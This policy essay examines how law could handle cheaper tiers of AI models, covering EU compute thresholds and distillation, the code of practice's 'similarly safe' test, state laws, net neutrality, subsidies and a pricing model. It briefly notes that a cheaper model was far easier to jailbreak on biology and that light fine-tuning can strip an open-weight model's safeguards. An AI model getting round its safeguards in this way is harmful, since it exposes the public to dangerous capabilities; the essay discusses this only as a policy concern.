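Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of tying a safety feature to an optional extra. Each plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and an alert was supposed to warn pilots when their readings differed. Boeing meant the alert to be standard, but the software made it work only on planes with an optional display. Boeing noticed the error in 2017 and decided to leave the fix for a later software update. Most airlines hadn't bought the display, and the alert didn't work on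 either of the planes that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, bad data from one sensor triggered an automatic system that pushed the nose down. The alert wouldn't have switched that system off, but Indonesian investigators listed its absence as a contributing factor in the first crash because it could have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor after the previous flight. The US aviation regulator required a working alert on every MAX before letting the planes fly again.

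Enabling that alert cost very little per plane. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding, cost more, and carmakers sold it as an extra on many models. The United States required it on all new cars from the 2012 model year. The regulator estimated that it would add about $111 to the cost of a car that already had anti-lock brakes, and would save at least 5,300 lives a year once every car had it. Carmakers still sell cheap and expensive cars that differ in other ways.

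A regulator could ask the same question about every safeguard missing from a cheap AI tier, such as the activation classifiers that OpenAI uses on Sol but not on Luna. If a safeguard costs little to add, the provider should need a good reason to leave it out.

### How EU law treats a cheaper version

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

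Whether a cheaper version of a model has the same duties as the original depends partly on how the provider made it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anything the same provider does to a model after its main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. A copy of a flagship model with its weights rounded to lower precision therefore keeps the flagship's duties. A smaller model trained to imitate the flagship, a technique called distillation, is harder to classify. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that blur the line between one model and another, but the smaller model may have had a large training run of its own.

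If the student counts as a separate model, its provider adds up the computing used to build it. This total includes the computing the teacher used to write non-public training text, even text the provider threw away, but not the computing used to train the teacher.

Under the guidelines' formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, training a student with 20 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Writing a token takes about a third as much computing per parameter as training on one. If a teacher with 500 billion parameters wrote 2 trillion of the tokens, that would add 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the student would stay well below the threshold. If the teacher wrote 10 trillion, the total would rise to 1.24 × 10²⁵ and the law would presume systemic risk. The total excludes the computing used to train the teacher, which may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

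A small student model can fall below the compute threshold even if it has learned dangerous skills from a very large teacher model. OpenAI gives Luna the same "High" rating in biology as Sol, so compute is a poor guide to this danger. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

A company that modifies someone else's model legally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below this level. Using a little extra training to remove an open-weight model's safeguards would usually fall below it too, although that could be far more dangerous than extensive training on Finnish text.

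Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports newer guidelines on general-purpose models but gives two dates for them, so a provider should check the current text before relying on these thresholds.

### When a smaller model counts as "similarly safe"

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, comes closest to comparing a cheap model with a flagship. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a provider do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider applies three conditions to each kind of risk:

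- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on short tests of general ability and of abilities related to the risk. The provider may ignore small increases that don't add materially to the risk.
- It knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

A model that meets these conditions doesn't need evaluation by independent experts. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on sale before the code appeared in July 2025. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

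*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's models to explain the clause. If Anthropic releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, it can show that Opus is safe and rely on that result for the other two if they have similar safeguards.

OpenAI's range of models shows why that might not work. GPT-6 Luna would probably meet the condition on ability compared with GPT-6 Astra. But in OpenAI's tests, Luna was far easier to jailbreak on high-risk biology. OpenAI would struggle to call Luna similarly safe on biological risk unless it could show that Luna's weaker abilities made up for the difference.

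The last condition also covers only known differences. A provider that left its cheapest model out of a jailbreak test would have no difference to report. Under the code, providers should use a wider safety margin when measurements are uncertain, which helps a little. Requiring the same manipulation tests for every model on general sale would be simpler.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, prefers technical talks with companies but expects to use its formal powers when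 these aren't enough. Outsiders may therefore learn little about how it applies the "similarly safe" clause.

### Distilled models in New York and California

New York briefly had a much more direct rule. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act of December 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. An amendment signed in March 2026 removed that clause. The amendment also removed a requirement for a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

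The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same definition, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Neither law mentions distillation, but both count the operations used for any later training or other material changes a developer makes to an earlier model toward the threshold.

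| How the cheaper model was made | EU guidelines | New York and California |
|---|---|---|
| The provider rounds or prunes its flagship | Same model, same duties | Probably covered, because the flagship's training counts |
| The provider trains a separate student | Unclear; if separate, the teacher's training doesn't count | Covered only if the student's own training exceeds 10²⁶ |
| Another company modifies the model | New provider above one-third of the original computing | Possibly covered, because the original training may count |

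So two cheap models that behave identically could have different legal duties.

Even for the models they cover, the state laws mainly require disclosure. A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" version, but large developers set their own criteria for what that means. California only encourages developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold. Its legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition, which would be a good opportunity to restore something like New York's distillation clause.

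These laws do very little about reliability. Both states define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A free model that gives thousands of people slightly worse medical advice wouldn't meet that definition. Ordinary consumer law could apply if the provider misled customers, for example by advertising the free model as equal to the paid one.

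### Net neutrality and India's ban

Net neutrality requires internet providers to treat traffic equally, whoever sends it. EU rules have required this since 2016, but they let providers charge more for faster connections or larger data allowances. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that mobile companies can't exempt favoured apps from a customer's data limit. A mobile company in the EU therefore can't offer unlimited ChatGPT while charging for the data that Claude uses. The rules don't stop OpenAI from selling Luna and Astra at different prices.

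An equivalent rule for AI would keep the tiers but require equal treatment within each one. For instance, a provider couldn't slow down requests on a plan because they came from a competitor's app. This would limit favouritism with little effect on the number of plans, though a rule against charging more for some uses could make specialised plans harder to sell.

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission adopted strong net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, ruling that the agency lacked the power to impose them. California still has its own net neutrality law. An AI rule based on an old statute could be struck down too, so its supporters would do better to seek new legislation.

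India came closer to abolishing a free tier in February 2016, when its telecoms regulator prohibited companies from charging different prices for data according to its content. Facebook then withdrew its Free Basics service in India. Free Basics had given mobile customers free access to a small selection of websites, including Facebook, while the rest of the internet cost money. Supporters argued that limited access was better than none, but critics feared that poor users would be stuck in a version of the internet that Facebook controlled.

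Poor users weren't left offline for long. In September 2016 a new mobile company, Jio, launched with free data and started a price war. Indian data prices fell by more than 90% between 2014 and 2018. The ban didn't cause that fall, but the outcome shows that removing a limited free service does much less harm when a rival is ready to offer full service cheaply. India's rule covers telecoms companies, not chatbot plans.

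### Price discrimination law and rival developers

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 probably doesn't help an American developer who pays more per token than a competitor. The act restricts sellers from charging competing businesses different prices when this could harm competition, but it covers only goods "of like grade and quality", and access to a model on someone else's computers is probably a service. A small model also isn't the same grade as a flagship, and consumers who buy subscriptions for themselves aren't competing businesses. Sellers can defend discounts that reflect lower costs or match a competitor's offer.

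Extending the act to AI would mainly affect private contracts, since published API prices are usually the same for everyone. Small developers might then pay the same as large ones, but a provider could equalize prices by ending large customers' discounts.

A refusal to sell can hurt a developer more than a high price. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an article credited to ChatGPT-6, describes two cases from 2025. Anthropic reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the company, which made a coding assistant. Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI and accused it of breaking terms against using Claude to build a competing product. Both decisions were public at the time, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on this article.

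US law rarely obliges a company to deal with its rivals. EU law traditionally requires access only when a competitor can't do without it, which is hard to argue while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell strong models. In February 2025, however, the EU's highest court ruled that a dominant company may have to open a platform it built for other firms to use, even if a competitor could do without it. The case concerned Google's Android Auto, but the ruling might also apply to a dominant AI provider's API, since other companies are meant to build on it. Hetzscholdt reports that the Commission ordered Meta, as an interim measure, to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp. That order helps the assistants reach customers but doesn't require anyone to sell a model.

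The case for a duty to provide access is strongest when a provider competes with its own customers. A small company may spend a year building on Claude and then find that Anthropic sells a similar product. But a general duty would help rivals copy a flagship model through distillation, and a court or regulator would have to set a fair price for a product that changes every few months. The duty could also conflict with vetting for dangerous capabilities.

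A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It could require providers to publish their grounds for refusal, apply them equally to their own affiliates and competitors, and give perhaps 90 days' notice unless there was a security threat. Medicine offers a precedent for a limited right of access. Some brand-name drug companies refused to sell generic manufacturers the samples they needed for comparison tests, and in 2019 Congress let those manufacturers sue. A similar right could let competitors and researchers buy enough use of a model to test its safety. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for safety tests and benchmarks after the 2025 cut-off.

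None of these rules would affect an ability that the provider deliberately held back in training. According to Hetzscholdt, Anthropic limited Fable 5.2's progress in some areas of AI research, such as improving the design of language models, for safety reasons. Even a rival with full access to the model would get the weaker ability.

### Subsidies for phones and broadband

The United States has subsidised telephone service for poor households since 1985 through the Lifeline programme, which now pays up to $9.25 a month in most areas. In recent years, well under a third of eligible households have used it. A much larger scheme, the Affordable Connectivity Program, began at the end of 2021 and paid most participants up to $30 a month for broadband. It reached about 23 million households, then stopped in June 2024 when its $14.2 billion ran out.

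In a government survey, 68% of participants said they had no internet service or only unreliable service before joining. The rest already had a steady connection. If a third of the money had gone to households that would have paid for the same service anyway, the subsidy would have cost $45 a month for each additional household connected, instead of $30.

The subsidy also affected what companies sold. In 2022, twenty internet providers agreed with the White House to offer eligible households a plan of at least 100 megabits a second for no more than $30. The subsidy covered the full price, so these households got the plan free. A government could similarly pay for an AI plan that met minimum standards for ability, usage allowance and safety. Existing programmes pay for internet connections, not chatbots, so Congress would have to create a new one.

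### What tiered medicine prices achieved

In 2000, a year of HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. Several drug companies agreed to discounts for poor countries that cut the price to about $1,000, still far more than most patients could afford. In 2001, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic combination for $350 a year. Competition and bulk buying by international donors lowered the price further, and by 2023 the standard treatment cost less than $45.

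Tiered prices therefore helped, but competition from generics helped much more. Open-weight models can play a similar role in AI.

Low prices in one country also encourage resale in another. In 2002 investigators found that traders had shipped discounted HIV drugs meant for Africa back to Europe. AI companies can limit resale more easily, because they can check payment details and suspend shared accounts. Middle-income countries face a different problem. With vaccines, they often earn too much to qualify for the lowest prices and donor support, but pay several times what their poorer neighbours pay. An AI provider that offers only a rich-country and a poor-country price could leave many people in Brazil or South Africa without a suitable price or a subsidy.

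No general law requires AI companies to charge less in poor countries. OpenAI already charges less for Go in some markets because it expects to gain subscribers. If a government capped the price of the flagship plan below the cost of serving it, the company might withdraw the plan from that country.

### Public purchases, public models and public computing

A government can also use its size to get a discount. In 2025 California State University, a public system with about 460,000 students and 63,000 staff, agreed to pay roughly $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu, or about $1.80 per person a month. British ministers reportedly discussed a far larger deal with OpenAI that year, though the idea apparently didn't get far. It would have given everyone in the country ChatGPT Plus for up to £2 billion, or around £2.40 per person a month if that was the yearly cost.

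These prices are low because many people covered by the contract will hardly use the service, so $1.80 per person could work out to much more per active user. A buyer should ask for a price based on active use and compare it with the bulk price. Even $1.80 would take more than twice as large a share of a typical urban Indian family's budget as Plus takes of an American family's.

Estonia began with schools, launching its AI Leap programme in September 2025 for about 20,000 students in the upper years of secondary school. A contract for schools can specify a version that gives hints, like the one in the Turkish experiment. Public buyers risk becoming dependent on one supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US government agencies a year of their chatbots for $1, and an agency that reorganised its work around either one would be in a weak bargaining position when the price rose.

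A public model reduces that dependence. Swiss public institutions released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters that anyone can download. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, which a commercial provider has little reason to prioritise. Apertus is much less capable than current flagship models, and most people would need a hosted app to use it.

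Public computing helps researchers and small developers more than ordinary users. India, for example, subsidises AI chips for researchers and small developers. California's SB 53 plans a public cloud called CalCompute. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a group of 14 unpaid members has to deliver the plan by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature provides money. Such a cloud could give an academic team enough computing to test a provider's cheap model independently.

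### What these measures do to a menu of two versions

The earlier example with high and low users shows when a well-meant rule takes away the cheap version. High users value each unit of quality at 10 and low users at 6, and serving someone at quality q costs q²/2.

Suppose a law sets a minimum quality m that is above what the seller would choose for low users. The seller then earns 6m − m²/2 from each low user, but has to leave each high user a gain of 4m to keep them on the expensive version. If h is the share of high users, the seller keeps the cheap version only if

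(1 − h)(6m − m²/2) ≥ 4hm, which means m ≤ 12 − 8h/(1 − h).

The limit is 9.33 when a quarter of users are high types and 4 when half are. The table shows what low types get under different rules.

| Rule | A quarter of users are high types | Half are high types |
|---|---|---|
| None | Quality 4.67 for 28 | Quality 2 for 12 |
| Minimum quality of 3 | Quality 4.67 for 28 | Quality 3 for 18 |
| Minimum quality of 6 | Quality 6 for 36 | No service |
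| One version for everyone, at a quality the seller chooses | Quality 6 for 36 | No service |
| Everyone must get the top version | No service | No service |

A ban on the cheap tier leaves the seller with one version. It can sell a quality of 6 to everyone and earn 18 per user, or sell a quality of 10 to high users alone and earn 50 from each. It drops the low users once high users make up more than 36% of the market. Without the ban, it would serve low users until that share reached 60%, so the ban leaves them without service when the share is between 36% and 60%.

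If the law requires every customer to get the top version, the seller has to charge 60 to keep the low users, and earns only 10 per user. Even if high users are only a quarter of the market, the seller would earn more by serving them alone at a price of 100, an average of 12.5 across all users in the market.

A moderate minimum can raise total welfare. When a quarter of users are high users, a minimum of 6 increases total benefit after costs from 25.3 to 26 per user. The gain goes to high users, whose price falls from 81.33 to 76, while low users still pay exactly what the product is worth to them. A low user who could spend no more than 30 would lose access, because the cheap version now costs 36. If the minimum is so strict that the cheap version disappears, high users lose their discount as well.

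A safety requirement that adds cost without making the product more attractive to users can lead the seller to drop the cheap version. If a quarter of users are high users, the seller keeps the cheap version as long as the extra safeguards cost less than 10.89 per low user. If half are high users, the limit falls to 2. A regulator should therefore find out how profitable the cheap tier is before assuming the provider can absorb the cost.

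A subsidy can also fail to help the people it is meant for. In the earlier example where a quarter of users are high users, suppose the government gives each low user a voucher worth 10. The seller can raise the price of the cheap version from 28 to 38, leaving low users no better off. High users don't get the voucher, so the higher price makes the cheap version less attractive to them, and the seller can charge them 10 more as well. Even if the government capped the cheap version's price at 28, the seller could lower its quality to 3 and low users with a voucher would still buy it. The voucher therefore needs both a price cap and a minimum quality, which the American broadband pledge had.

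A free public model gives users an alternative to the private seller. If its quality were 3, each low user would gain 18 from it, the most the private seller could offer them without making a loss. The seller would stop selling its cheap version and cut the price of its top version from 81.33 to 70. Low users would have a weaker model than before but pay nothing for it, and taxpayers would pay 4.5 for each of them.

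All these results assume a single seller. If several sellers competed, low users would keep more of the benefit from a minimum or a voucher, although a strict minimum could still make serving them unprofitable.

A provider can't raise the price of a free plan to cover a new cost, so it would more likely reduce the allowance or show more ads. The earlier estimate of $1.05 a month per free user pays for about 350 requests on GPT-6 Luna. The same money would pay for 318 if extra safety checks made each request 10% more expensive, or 17 if a law required GPT-6 Sol on the free plan. Most free users would probably accept the drop to 318, but 17 requests a month could make the plan useless for daily study.

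### Matching the measure to the problem

The evidence favours setting a safety minimum by testing for specific dangers and requiring inexpensive safeguards on every tier, since neither needs a better model. Among measures to improve affordability, conditional subsidies and support for competing models are less likely than a ban on weaker versions to remove a useful free plan.

| Problem | Measure | Precedent | Main risk |
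|---|---|---|---|
| The cheap model is less safe than the flagship | Equivalence test for specific dangers | Generic medicines | The test misses a danger, or is so strict that the provider drops the tier |
| The provider leaves a safeguard off the cheap tier | Require it on every tier | 737 MAX alert; stability control in cars | The provider cuts allowances to pay for it |
| A distilled model falls outside AI law | Cover models by ability as well as computing | New York's original distillation clause | Small developers get duties meant for large ones |
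| A free plan traps people on a weak version | Ban the weak version | India's ban on differential data pricing | Poor users lose service if no rival replaces it |
| A supplier favours its own products | Equal terms and notice before refusal | Net neutrality; samples for generic drug makers | Easier copying of the flagship, and disputes over price |
| Poor households can't afford a good plan | Voucher with a price cap and a minimum quality | US broadband subsidy | The money runs out or goes to people who would have paid |
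| Prices are too high for poorer countries | Local prices and competing models | HIV medicines | Middle-income countries fall between the tiers |
| Schools or public services lack access | Bulk purchase | California State University's contract | Dependence on one supplier |
| No company serves a language or research need well | Public model or computing | Apertus; CalCompute | The public version falls behind or never gets funding |
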